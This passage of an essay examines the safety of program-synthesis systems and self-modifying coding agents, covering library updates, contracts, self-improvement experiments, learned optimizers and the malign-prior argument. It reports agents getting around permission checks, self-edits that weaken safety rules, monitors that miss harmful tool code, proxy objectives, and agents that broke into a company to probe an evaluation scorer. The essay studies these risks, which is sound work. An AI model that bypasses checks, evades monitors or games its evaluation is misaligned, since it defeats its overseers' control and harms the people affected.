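Balog and colleagues compared DeepCoder with the same search guided only by how common each function is overall. For three-step programs, with about two million candidates, one version of the search solved 60% of the tasks in 27 milliseconds with the network and 861 milliseconds without it. The network made the search about 30 times faster, but the system could manage without it on tasks this small. For five-step programs, with about ten billion candidates, the search without the network exceeded the 10,000-second limit in two of the comparisons. As programs get longer, a system with a fixed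 time limit cannot solve some tasks without the network.

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder without its guide and without its ability to build a library. On drawing pictures and building block towers, the full system solved nearly all the test tasks, and no alternative solved more than 60%. The guide also helped build deeper libraries, so the library's contribution was partly due to the guide.

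For this reason, it is hard to say how much of a system's ability is in its guide. The compiler's error messages raised GPT-5's success rate on the Idris exercises by 57 percentage points, but the compiler would have solved none of them without a model to write the programs.

Even a guide that isn't a neural network can also change which programs the system finds. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared a search guided by a measure of error with one that drew components at random under the same rules. In the guided search, 45% of the programs found were more than 70% accurate, compared with 2% in the random search. The paper concludes that guidance was "populating a different region of the space" rather than finding the same programs faster.

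Narcissus solved 40% of the ARC tasks by adding search to a language model, whose original proposals solved 13%. Elsewhere the paper reports that the proposals solved 0 to 7%, depending on the model. These figures are low because the models had to write in a specialized language that is rare in their training data, so they don't measure how well the models solve puzzles when they can use Python.

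Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that some of the guide's ability can be turned into code. In *ReaComp*, they gave AI coding agents about 100 records of a language model's attempts at tasks and asked the agents to write a program that could solve such tasks. The resulting solvers search for programs without calling a language model.

The main tasks were to find a sequence of text replacements that fits a set of examples. The order matters because replacing "ab" with "c" and then "c" with "d" turns "abc" into "dd", but the reverse order turns it into "cd". The easier tasks needed two to five replacements, and the harder ones up to 20.

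| Method | Easier tasks solved | Harder tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (gpt-oss-120b), 32 attempts per task | 93.8% | 68.4% |
| Qwen agent working on each task separately | 87.2% | 24.9% |
| One solver written by a Qwen agent | 65.7% | 74.7% |
| Seven solvers together, six of them by Qwen | 91.3% | 84.7% |
| Seven solvers, then the language model for the rest | 93.9% | 85.8% |

On the harder tasks, a solver written by a Qwen agent solved three times as many as an agent using the same model did by working on them directly. Writing the solver cost 85 cents, compared with about $224 for the direct attempts. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the agent that wrote the solver had seen the other model's records. But it is a small example of what Tegmark hopes for, a neural network that exports an ability as a program that works better than the network.

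Naik and colleagues count a task as solved if the program fits all the examples. On the harder set, the successful programs from the seven solvers were on average more complex than the ones the researchers had used to make the examples, so some are probably different rules that happen to fit.

The solvers also did less well outside text replacement. On a set of logic puzzles, the better solver solved 68.4% and the language model with feedback solved 79.6%, although the solver did better on the hardest quarter. These tasks all use small languages with a few simple operations, and nobody has yet compiled a guide for general programming in this way. A person can read a solver, but a language model wrote it, so she would face all the difficulties of reading such programs.

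### Neural networks inside the finished program

Even if no neural network guides the search, the synthesized program may contain one. Chollet allowed for this when he described his design to Patel. It makes sense for perception, because nobody knows how to write short code that recognizes a face.

Suppose a synthesized program counts the people in a photo. It divides the photo into 20 regions, calls a function named contains_person on each, and adds up the results. An auditor could confirm in a minute that the logic is right. But if contains_person is a neural network that is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, all 20 answers are right only about 36% of the time. The auditor also can't tell from the code when the network fails, such as on people in wheelchairs or in the dark.

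She can still prove a few things about the program, such as that the count will be between 0 and 20 whatever the network returns. But if the program opens a door only when the count is zero, that guarantee doesn't protect someone standing behind the door, because the count could be zero by mistake.

Chaudhuri describes two other ways of combining code and networks. One, HOUDINI, searches for programs that connect neural modules from a library, and adds newly trained modules to that library for later use. It was better than purely neural methods for transferring skills at learning tasks that involve calculations on images. Its programs have a readable structure, but a growing share of what they do could come from modules that people can't read.

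PROPEL, a method for training controllers, adds a neural network's output to a program's. The program contributes expert knowledge, and the network adjusts it based on data. Chaudhuri reports that these controllers cope better with changes in their environment than purely neural ones, partly because they memorize fewer details of their training.

Reading only the program in such a controller could be misleading. If a car's code sets the steering two degrees to the left and the network adds ten degrees to the right, the car turns right. If the developers limited the network's contribution to one degree, someone who read the code would know the steering angle to within a degree. A tighter limit would make the code a more reliable guide to the steering, but it would also leave the network less able to correct the code's mistakes.

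## Libraries and agents that rewrite their own code

An inspection or proof applies to the version of the program that was examined. A system that learns by changing its own library keeps producing new versions, so the findings can be out of date within a day, even if every line of code stays readable.

### One cap and many callers

Suppose a company runs driverless vans on programs written by a search system. The library contains a function called limit_speed, which returns the requested speed or 10 km/h, whichever is lower. Twenty programs that move vans around the depot call this function. An engineer reads all twenty and confirms that each one passes every speed through limit_speed before sending it to the motor. A loaded van that brakes at 2 m/s² needs just under 2 meters to stop from 10 km/h, and its sensors detect obstacles up to 5 meters ahead, so she approves the programs.

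The system then gets a new task, a delivery by motorway. At 10 km/h the van would arrive hours late, so the search tries changing the 10 in limit_speed to 100, and the new route passes its test. Any depot program that sets the van to full speed can now drive it at up to 100 km/h, and the van needs about 193 meters to stop from that speed. The twenty programs themselves are unchanged, so the engineer will find no difference if she compares them with her copies. The test for the motorway route never ran them.

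The depot programs would have been fine if the system had left limit_speed unchanged and added a second function, limit_speed_motorway. DreamCoder expands its library in roughly this way, adding functions built from earlier ones. But a new function still affects the programs the system writes next. If the test for a new depot program measures only how quickly the van reaches its bay, a program that calls limit_speed_motorway will score better than one that calls limit_speed. The engineer can therefore infer little about the next program from the twenty she has already approved.

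### Contracts and what they cost

Programmers can guard against this with a contract, which is a specification for a single function. The contract for limit_speed might require the result to always be between 0 and 10. A proof that a depot van can stop in time then relies only on the contract, not on the code inside the function. If the system tries to change the 10 to 100, the proof that limit_speed meets its contract fails, because an input of 50 now gives 50, and the checker rejects the update before any van runs it. If the system instead finds a faster way to calculate the same cap, it has to prove only that the new code meets the contract, and nobody needs to recheck the callers.

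Sometimes the contract has to change. If the developers raise its limit from 10 to 100 km/h, every proof that relied on the old limit must be redone. The depot programs would fail, because a van going at 100 km/h can't stop within 5 meters. A program that only displays the speed would pass, because it only needs to know that the number isn't negative.

This rechecking can spread. If twenty programs call limit_speed and twenty more call each of those, a change to the contract could require up to 420 new proofs. Claude Opus 5.5's proofs for VeriContest cost about $1.35 each, so 420 would cost about $570. That is cheap for one change, but a system that changed such contracts a hundred times a day would spend more than $50,000 a day. Proofs for code that controls vans would also cost more, because that code is harder to verify than short contest programs. When a new proof fails, the developers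 have to either search longer for one or give up a caller that may still be safe.

Somebody also has to write the contracts. If limit_speed's contract said only that the result never exceeds the speed requested, both versions of the function would meet it. If the system could rewrite contracts as well as code, it could change the limit to 100 in both. The proof for limit_speed would then succeed, and the vans would be protected only if the depot programs had their own contracts that the system couldn't edit.

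It takes less work to have each program name the exact version of every function it uses. The depot programs would then keep the old limit_speed whatever happened to the new one, but they wouldn't get repairs either. If engineers found that 10 km/h was too fast on ice and lowered the cap to 5, all twenty programs would keep the 10 km/h cap until somebody updated them.

Contracts, unlike pinned versions, can cover a library's future updates. If the first version meets its contracts, and the system accepts an update only with a proof that the contracts still hold, then every later version meets them too, by the same reasoning that proves a sorting program correct for lists of every length. As in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, nobody has to trust the system that writes the updates, as long as it can't alter the contracts or the proof checker.

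### A machine that proves its own improvements

*Gödel Machines*, a 2003 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a problem solver that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change would increase its utility. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and its utility function, a formula that scores how well it is doing. Part of the code searches for these proofs, and the machine can rewrite any part of its code.

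The proof has to show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for an even better rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore claims that each rewrite is globally optimal, meaning the machine can't get stuck with a change that looks good only compared with similar ones. In *2006* (2007), an essay on 75 years of AI research, he adds that this holds even for rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. To justify such a rewrite, a proof would have to account for everything the machine might do afterward, because later changes would no longer need proofs.

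The user chooses the utility function, and the machine's proofs concern only that function. If a Gödel machine ran the vans and its utility were the number of parcels delivered, it might well produce a valid proof that raising the cap increases utility. To protect the depot, the utility function would have to penalize collisions enough to outweigh the extra deliveries.

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, without restrictive assumptions, it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests seems likely to help a coding agent, but a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. This is a good argument against requiring proofs of improvement, but a much weaker one against requiring proofs of safety properties, since proving that limit_speed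 never returns more than 10 takes a line or two. Developers could test whether a change helps and require proofs only for a short list of properties that must stay true.

### Testing changes instead of proving them

The Darwin Gödel Machine judges its changes by tests alone. It starts with one coding agent, made of a language model and a Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The system rewrites only the Python, and the model's weights stay fixed. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. It proposes a new feature based on logs of that agent's past attempts, which the agent then adds to its own code to produce a new version. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

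After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20% for the original agent. SWE-bench consists of problems from real software projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were sensible engineering, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best. They also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%.

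Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped the system improve. Performance dropped twice in the line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent, and a version of the system that always built on its latest agent improved less. An auditor may therefore find that a deployed agent descends from one that nobody would have deployed.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify bad behavior from one generation to the next, although they found no harmful behavior in their agents. The system is instructed to seek general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. Its developers have explained this partly as a way to stop agents from specializing too narrowly in the benchmark, according to Roesner and Kohno's *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026). Roesner and Kohno also found that poisoned benchmarks can contaminate self-modifying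 coding agents, and that the contamination often persists after the agents evolve further on clean benchmarks.

### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't alter the human-written procedure that turns an agent's failures into instructions for its next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program that contains the code for doing tasks and the code for modifying agents, and it can edit both.

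The experiments tested the system on coding, predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. In coding, it did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Its accuracy at predicting paper acceptance rose from zero to 71%, but it started at zero only because the first version didn't give its answers in the required format. An existing human-designed system scored 63%.

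More importantly, the system appears to have become better at improving agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took the modifying code that had evolved on papers and robots and gave it 50 rounds to develop an agent for a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. It produced agents that graded 63% of the solutions correctly, while the original modifying code made no progress. The gain was almost the same when they transferred only the modifying code, without the task code. The evolved code had added a tracker that compares scores across generations and a memory of what it had learned. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues caution that this doesn't show unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

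The modifying code is like limit_speed, and every later version of the system calls it. If an early edit makes it give more weight to benchmark scores and less to keeping permission checks in place, the altered procedure makes all subsequent edits. An auditor who approved the original procedure would know little about the edits made a hundred rounds later.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the procedure fixed but gives it better evidence. Its predecessors edit an agent after looking at one failed attempt at one task. The new system also lets the agent compare its attempts at different tasks, or compare its own attempt with one by an agent from another branch of the family tree. With a fairly small open model, accuracy on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 51% to 93%, compared with 78% for the predecessor after the same number of evaluations and edits. Liu and colleagues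 did no dedicated safety audit of the evolved agents, and they warn that a bad self-edit can persist in an agent's descendants.

| System | What it can rewrite | What a new version has to pass | What people kept fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theory only) | All of its code | A proof that the rewrite increases utility | Nothing in its code |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around the language model | A check that it runs and can still edit code; its test score affects how often it has offspring | The model, the choice of parents and the procedure that proposes changes |
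| Hyperagents | The same code and the procedure that proposes changes | Test scores | The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The code around the language model | Test scores | The model, the selection rules and the three ways of making an edit |

None of the three systems people have built requires any proof, so the argument that contracts can hold in every future version doesn't apply to them.

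### What happens to safety over many updates

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that both get around a permission check. The first does this once and keeps no record. The second stores the workaround as a reusable skill, gets a high score for it and uses it again in later work. A model trained on that work may then pick up the same habit.

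Gong and colleagues describe six ways in which a system that updates itself can go wrong. Its priorities can drift, later updates can build on earlier errors, and false or harmful information can get into its memory. Updates can also weaken a safety constraint while improving performance, a faulty evaluator can keep choosing bad updates, and these problems can spread to successor systems. Because the six can overlap, Gong and colleagues recommend testing each version and also tracking the system through its whole series of updates and its successors.

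*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful experiment on this. The experiment started with small programs that correctly decide whether to allow an action, for example by checking whether a user's permission is still valid. Language models then rewrote the programs over several generations, usually to make them more efficient. The researchers separately recorded what each program did, so a program couldn't look safe by refusing everything.

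A program can save money by looking up a user's permission once and remembering the answer until the user's access token changes. This shortcut passed every test. After four generations, the researchers introduced a situation the tests hadn't covered. For example, a permission could now depend on a grant from somebody else, and withdrawing that grant didn't change the user's token, so the remembered answer could be out of date. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse actions they should have allowed, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. The original programs also stayed correct, because they checked the permission every time. Unlike in the van example, where the code changed and the depot stayed the same, safe code became unsafe here because its surroundings changed.

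The researchers then ran the same kind of task with the archive and selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system. In 22 of 48 histories, the system kept choosing an unsafe program through 100 rounds, even though its archive contained a correct one, because it ranked programs by their scores from before the change. When the researchers updated the scores and let the search continue, all 48 histories ended with a correct program on the main tests. On new combinations of events, 3 of the 48 final programs were still unsafe.

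Rejecting bad updates wasn't enough, because sometimes the program in use and both of its proposed replacements failed the tests. A common rule is to keep the current program when this happens. In 14 such cases, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as editors, keeping it never restored safety, while going back to the original program always did. Repairs also worked better when they started from the original code. When both methods were tried on the same 42 failed programs, editing the current code left 14 unsafe after six generations, and editing the original code left one.

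Systems that fully tested every program from the start, or that went back to an older program that passed the current tests, ended with correct programs that still cost over 43% less to run. That figure leaves out the cost of testing, so a program has to run often enough for the savings to cover it. The experiment was also easier than real life because every history began with a correct program, people had written down exactly which actions were allowed, and the language models doing the editing never changed.

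*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a commercial product, a personal assistant that handles a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each run, the assistant could change either its instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools and skills during ordinary tasks. The researchers then stopped it from changing and compared it with a copy that had never modified itself. Across 720 later tasks, the self-modifying assistants completed 47% and broke a safety rule in 44%, while the copies completed 36% and never broke a safety rule.

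That contrast overstates the effect, because the researchers had looked for tests that the unmodified copy passed safely. Across every version of the tests they tried, the self-modifying assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the unmodified copies failed 833 (24%). The difference is smaller but still clear, although these tests also came from a search for failures that self-modification causes.

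Assistants that could change their tools and skills broke safety rules most often, in 56% of the tests, compared with 39% for those that could change their instructions and 37% for those that could change how they handled memory. One assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked, when it should have removed them by default. Every later task that used the tool without mentioning privacy would then expose those details.

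The researchers also built a monitor that reads an assistant's written reasoning and blocks responses that look dangerous. In a test on one of the models, it caught about 90% of the harmful responses that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools. When it missed a response that came from a tool, the reasoning could look harmless because the flaw was in the code that the assistant called. As with limit_speed, a monitor that checks only the caller misses a fault in the function. But anyone who opened the tool's code could see the faulty default. This kind of fault may be more common than a bad habit in a network's weights, but it may also be easier to find.

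Agents can also become less safe without writing any code. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports on agents that only stored memories of harmless tasks. Attacks on them succeeded more often soon after they started learning, and the success rate never returned to its original level for any model. Safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

Stricter rules for accepting updates can prevent harmful changes, but they can also block useful ones. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards halved the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The tests that selected updates agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time, with or without the safeguards, so the safeguards made the agents more cautious but no better at telling good updates from bad ones.

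### A difference that people can read

These results don't show that rewriting code is riskier than retraining a network. Das and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even harmless further training weakened a model's safety. Such training may slightly change billions of weights, and a list of the differences wouldn't tell a reader what the network will now do. The edit to limit_speed, in contrast, changes 10 to 100 on a single line.

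Developers can log such changes automatically. Zhang, Hu and colleagues keep the code and ancestry of every agent in their archive, so they can trace where a feature came from and go back to an earlier version. The published logs for Hyperagents include every code change, prompt and failure. In one note, a hyperagent recorded that an earlier change to the instructions for judging papers had gone too far, and the system was now accepting 94% of them. An auditor would find this useful, but a language model wrote the note, so she should check it like any other explanation a model gives of its own code.

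Developers can also undo retraining by restoring a saved copy of the old weights, but they then lose everything the network has learned since. With code, they can reverse one change and keep the others. For example, they could restore the cap of 10 and give the motorway route its own function.

Undoing a change has limits too. Gong and colleagues point out that removing the source of a problem may not remove its effects from the skills, data and successor systems that grew out of it. An older version also has to pass the current tests before it can serve as a fallback, because some programs in the permission experiment passed the old tests but failed after the conditions changed. And restoring limit_speed doesn't undo any injuries the van has already caused.

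A readable record can also leave out the most important change. In the three systems that people have built, the code surrounds a language model that does most of the reasoning. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent went from 50% to 59.5% on SWE-bench when the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could require changing only the model's name in the code.

Hyperagents raises the more general problem that systems able to modify themselves could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret", and warns that safeguards such as isolated test environments may become harder to maintain as the systems grow more capable. At present, one person could probably keep up. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new agents in about two weeks. If each involved 200 changed lines, reading them at 200 lines an hour would take 80 hours, or two weeks of full-time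 work. A run a hundred times faster would need a hundred readers, and reviewers at software companies are already falling behind.

An auditor can save time by reading only the changes that led to the agent she must approve, since most agents in an archive are not its ancestors. This shortcut is less reliable for the Mendel Gödel Machine, because its agents learn from attempts by agents in other branches and write their own version of what they see instead of copying the code. A fault could therefore move from one branch to another without leaving any matching text.

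Contracts address the warning better than faster reading does. If the important functions have contracts that the system can't edit, an auditor can skip every update that leaves the contracts unchanged, however many there are, because the proof checker has already checked those updates against the contracts. She needs to read only the requests to change a contract, which should be much rarer. Contracts would protect the depot, but they wouldn't reveal that a system for answering customers had gradually become more manipulative, because manipulation has no formal definition.

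### Evidence that safety properties persist

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats as an open question whether a self-improving loop can preserve a safety property from cycle to cycle when people have no say in its goals, feedback, updates or actions. The experiments so far can't answer this, because the self-modifying programs described here ran for a couple of hundred rounds at most, usually with either the editor or the tests fixed.

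A convincing study would specify the safety properties in advance, run for thousands of updates, and let the agent change its own improvement procedure, as in Hyperagents. The researchers would change the environment partway through, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues did, and include some tests that never influence which version survives. They would also record every version that ran, because a correct final program doesn't show that earlier versions behaved safely. In one of the permission experiments, every history that Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited ended with a correct program, but some included unauthorized actions earlier. An unmodified copy of the agent should take the same tests, and researchers should not select tests on the basis that this copy passes them.

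The permission experiment also used too few histories to rule out rare failures. Even if all 48 had been safe on every test, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one history in a thousand fails, researchers would need about 3,000 histories without a failure.

The most useful experiment for program-based AI would let a system rewrite its library's code but not the contracts that the code must satisfy. Researchers could count how many harmful updates the contracts blocked and how many got through because no contract covered the harm. They could also measure how much ability the system lost and how much work the proofs took. If most of the harmful updates got through, readable code and formal proofs would offer little protection once a system starts to modify itself. If the contracts blocked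 nearly all of them without much lost ability or proof work, program-based systems would have a safety advantage that retrained networks can't yet match.

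## Whether program search can produce systems that pursue goals

Evolution is hard to reconcile with Chollet's claim that goals appear only when somebody adds them. It is a search that keeps whatever survives and reproduces, yet it produced people, who care about many other things and sometimes decide not to have children. Chollet told Carroll that human intelligence came out of such a search and that a computer could in theory repeat it, but he thought this would take too much computing to be a good idea in practice. Program search runs on a far smaller scale than evolution, but it might still return a program with an objective that nobody chose.

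### Two objectives that pass the same test

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how program search could accidentally produce a system that pursues goals. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it. The definition depends on how the system works, not what it achieves. A chess program that compares possible moves is an optimizer, but a program that just computes x·x is not. A bottle cap isn't one either, even though it keeps water in a bottle, because its designer did all the searching.

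If a program search returns an optimizer, the program has its own objective for choosing plans. The developers did not write that objective, only the test that the search used to choose the program.

Suppose they want a program that gets a robot out of a maze, and they test candidates on 50 mazes. In every one of them, the exit is a green square and nothing else is green. These two programs both compare possible routes and take the shortest one that reaches a target:

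`shortest_route(maze, to = exit)`

`shortest_route(maze, to = green)`

Both get the robot out of all 50 mazes. The developers then put the robot in a building with a gray exit and a green rug in the middle of the floor. With the first program it leaves, and with the second it goes to the rug and stays there. (Hubinger and colleagues use red doors, but the reasoning is the same.)

This is the same ambiguity as between x+x and x·x, but with a worse consequence. A program that doubles instead of squaring just gives a wrong number, whereas the second maze program navigates the new building as well as the first and finds another route to the rug if somebody blocks the direct path. Hubinger and colleagues describe the danger as a system whose "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

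The developers could add mazes with gray exits, which would eliminate the second program. But a third program might look for the nearest gap in the outer wall, and it would pass until somebody tested it in a building with a broken window.

### When a search would return a planner

Many tasks don't need a planner. A short list of rules is enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, so a search doesn't need to return anything more complicated. Chess has too many positions for a list of rules, and the best programs plan during the game.

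Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show when planning pays. They measure the work of a search in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates that remain. Suppose a search can do P bits of work and the program has to cope with N situations that have nothing in common. The search can spend its bits on rules for particular situations, or it can spend f(x) of them on finding a planner that does x bits of work itself whenever it runs. Each situation then gets

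(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P = 1,000 and finding a planner takes 50 bits for every bit of work it can do. With ten situations, rules alone give each one 100 bits, while using all 1,000 bits to find a planner gives each one only 20. With 1,000 situations, rules give each one a single bit and the planner still gives 20. These numbers are invented, and Hubinger and colleagues call their model a toy with questionable assumptions. But a general AI has to handle a huge number of unfamiliar situations, and in the model planners do better than rules when there are many situations.

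A preference for short programs also makes a search more likely to return a program that pursues goals. A program that lists every turn in one long maze might need 300 lines, while a general method for solving mazes might need 15. A search that prefers short programs could therefore return a program that solves every maze, even if the developers tested it on only one. Hubinger and colleagues think a search for the shortest source code is more likely to produce an optimizer than a method that stores a separate answer for each input, which never will.

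A search that favors short programs can also favor planners. This is a problem for advocates of program-based AI, because short programs are also easier for people to read. Developers could penalize running time instead, since a planner has to redo its work every time it runs. The search would then tend to produce long lists of special cases, which are safer in that they don't plan but harder to audit.

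Library learning makes planners even easier for program search to find. Once a library contains a function like shortest_route, any later program can plan by calling it, and the search only has to choose the target. This also keeps the objective separate from the planning code, which is an advantage. In the two maze programs, the objective is a single word at the end of the line. Hubinger and colleagues mention the option of building the optimization in by hand, so that the learned part supplies only the objective.

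The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues is theoretical and gives no examples. They wrote that the systems of the time didn't produce dangerous optimizers and that nobody knew whether later ones would. The closest case in program synthesis is the solvers that AI coding agents wrote for Naik and colleagues. Each solver searches for a sequence of text replacements that fits the given examples, so it meets the definition of an optimizer. However, the researchers had asked for solvers, so this doesn't show that program search will find an optimizer when nobody asks for one.

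The solvers are also harmless, because they can only propose text replacements. Chollet's claim is therefore partly right. A program can acquire an objective that nobody wrote, but it can't do the kind of damage he had in mind unless it can act outside its task, which a maze program that only moves in four directions can't do.

### Reasoners inside the simplest program

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a stranger argument in 2016 about an idealized predictor based on the Solomonoff prior. The predictor runs every possible program for as long as necessary and keeps the ones whose output matches the data so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's influence on the next prediction.

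Xu (2020) argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that some very short programs simulate entire universes. One candidate is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern and an instruction for which cell to read out could fit in about 16 bytes, though he allows for 10 to 1,000. If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in it. They might work out that their universe is a simple program, and that someone in another universe could be making important decisions with a predictor that runs all simple programs.

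The beings would then have a reason to influence it. They could make the cells that the program reads out match the other universe's data. Every correct prediction would increase their program's weight relative to programs that had made mistakes. When an important decision came up, they could switch to a false prediction that pushed the decision their way.

This works only if the program containing the simulated beings can compete with honest programs. An honest program has to specify the source of the data, perhaps one camera on one planet, and that takes a long description. The simulated beings could find the camera themselves by concentrating on places where predictions affect important decisions, so their program would need less of that description.

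One objection is that a program that predicts well and then gives deliberately false predictions must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu answers that the deception adds no length, because it comes from the beings' own reasoning and doesn't have to be written into the program. Another objection is that the beings can't observe which cells the program reads out, so they wouldn't know what to change. Xu suggests that they would guess the simplest places and send their message through several at once. The beings would also have to predict how the predictor behaves without the enormous amount of computation needed to run it. In the discussion *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant argues that such shortcuts are common, because algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency.

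Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, moved from rejecting the argument to taking it seriously. He came to think that the idealized predictor makes a real mistake by ignoring that it must itself be running on a computer somewhere in the world. He still lists many conditions that another universe would have to meet for the argument to hold. It must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power to spare, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. He guesses that the predictor probably isn't malign "in practice".

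There is much less reason to worry about real program searches, because they limit both the length and the running time of programs. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ different programs of 16 bytes. A computer that tested a million a second would take about 10²⁵ years to test them all, even if every program finished immediately. A search that gives each candidate one second would discard a simulation in which life has to evolve, because it would run too long. Most practical tasks also have far simpler solutions, such as squaring the input to get from 2 to 4 and from 3 to 9.

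Limiting how long programs can run does not remove the problem in principle. Commenters on Wyeth's essay discussed a predictor that runs only programs below a fixed length and running time. One pointed out that even if its total error were limited, the predictor could still make one false prediction at a moment that mattered.

A reviewer of Xu's essay thinks its argument applies to more than the idealized predictor. The reviewer suggests that any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations might ask why it sees what it sees, conclude that somebody is simulating it, and start trying to please the simulators. Another commenter doubted that such an abstract argument would outweigh motives tied to concrete people and events, noting that abstract arguments rarely do so in humans. If the reviewer is right, the danger comes from what a very capable AI comes to believe, and it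 would apply to neural networks as much as to synthesized programs.

### Why people turn tools into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people will give AI systems the ability to act even if they start out building tools, partly for commercial reasons. If a system for managing deliveries proposes 1,000 changes a day and a person needs a minute to approve each one, approval takes about 17 hours of work a day, and some changes will come too late. A competitor that lets its system make the changes itself avoids both the work and the delays.

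Branwen's other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. In program search, this would mean letting the system pick its own practice tasks and decide which functions to store. DreamCoder already does both to some extent.

Drexler disagrees about the incentive. He argues that AI is valuable for the services it provides, and that a single general agent has no compelling advantage over a collection of specialized systems. He also argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that human oversight improves results as well as safety. The delivery company could let a system reroute vans while its managers still decided which cities to serve. His argument seems plausible for large decisions that people make slowly, but it doesn't apply well to the many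 small ones. Drexler accepts that competition can favor bad systems in another way, by rewarding AI whose messages appeal to people for the wrong reasons.

Chollet replied by asking why anybody would want to give capable machines autonomous goals. One answer, based on Branwen's argument, is that it saves money. Chollet may still be right that this is a deliberate choice, but people could make it without intending harm.

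Minai (2025) goes further in *Bounded Alignment*, arguing that general intelligence can't exist without autonomy and drives of its own. In Minai's view, even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need to motivate itself, because one that kept asking for instructions would be "worse than useless". Minai concludes that we shouldn't expect such systems to behave better than well-behaved people and trained animals.

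This conclusion follows partly from Minai's definition of general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf. A waiter robot has to set subgoals, such as finding a clean fork, but these can entirely serve the restaurant's purposes. The example shows that useful systems need to choose how to achieve a goal, not that they need goals of their own.

### What the agents of 2026 did

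In June 2024, Chollet told Carroll that no machine acted without human mediation, if only because people had to keep every machine supplied with power. People also supplied the electricity for the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and people set their task. But the agents chose and carried out the steps of the attack themselves, without the kind of human mediation that might have prevented it.

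METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, published a report on the break-in in August 2026. It found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Nobody had asked them to break into another company to find this out. The break-in was a means of doing well on their assigned task, as going around a barrier is a means of reaching a rug. Chollet could fairly reply that OpenAI deliberately built agents and gave them tools and a task, but nobody had built in the attack.

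The break-in is only weak evidence about program search. The agents were neural networks, and the two ways Bengio expects networks to pick up unwanted drives, learning from human writing and training by reward, could both have contributed. The incident shows that agents can use harmful means to carry out an assigned task, but not that a program search can return anything that behaves this way. No synthesized program described so far contains enough knowledge of computers and companies to plan such an attack, although a future one might.

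### Whether readable code would expose a hidden objective

In the maze example, an engineer who saw "to = green" in the code would ask why the program wasn't looking for the exit. She could also recognize a planner more easily in code than in a network, since she could look for a loop that generates alternatives, scores them and keeps the best. Hubinger and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether a given network is an optimizer, because networks are hard to see inside and there is no precise general definition of an optimizer.

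An objective is harder to read when it is a formula. Suppose the program goes to the square with the highest value of

5 × green + 3 × edge − 0.1 × steps,

where "green" and "edge" are 1 if the square is green or on the outer wall, and 0 otherwise. In the 50 test mazes, the exit is both green and on the edge, so it usually wins. In the new building, a gray exit 20 steps away scores 3 − 2 = 1, while the green rug 10 steps away scores 5 − 1 = 4, and the robot goes to the rug. The engineer can work this out if she thinks of rugs. With 200 terms in the formula, she probably couldn't predict which square would win in a building she had never seen.

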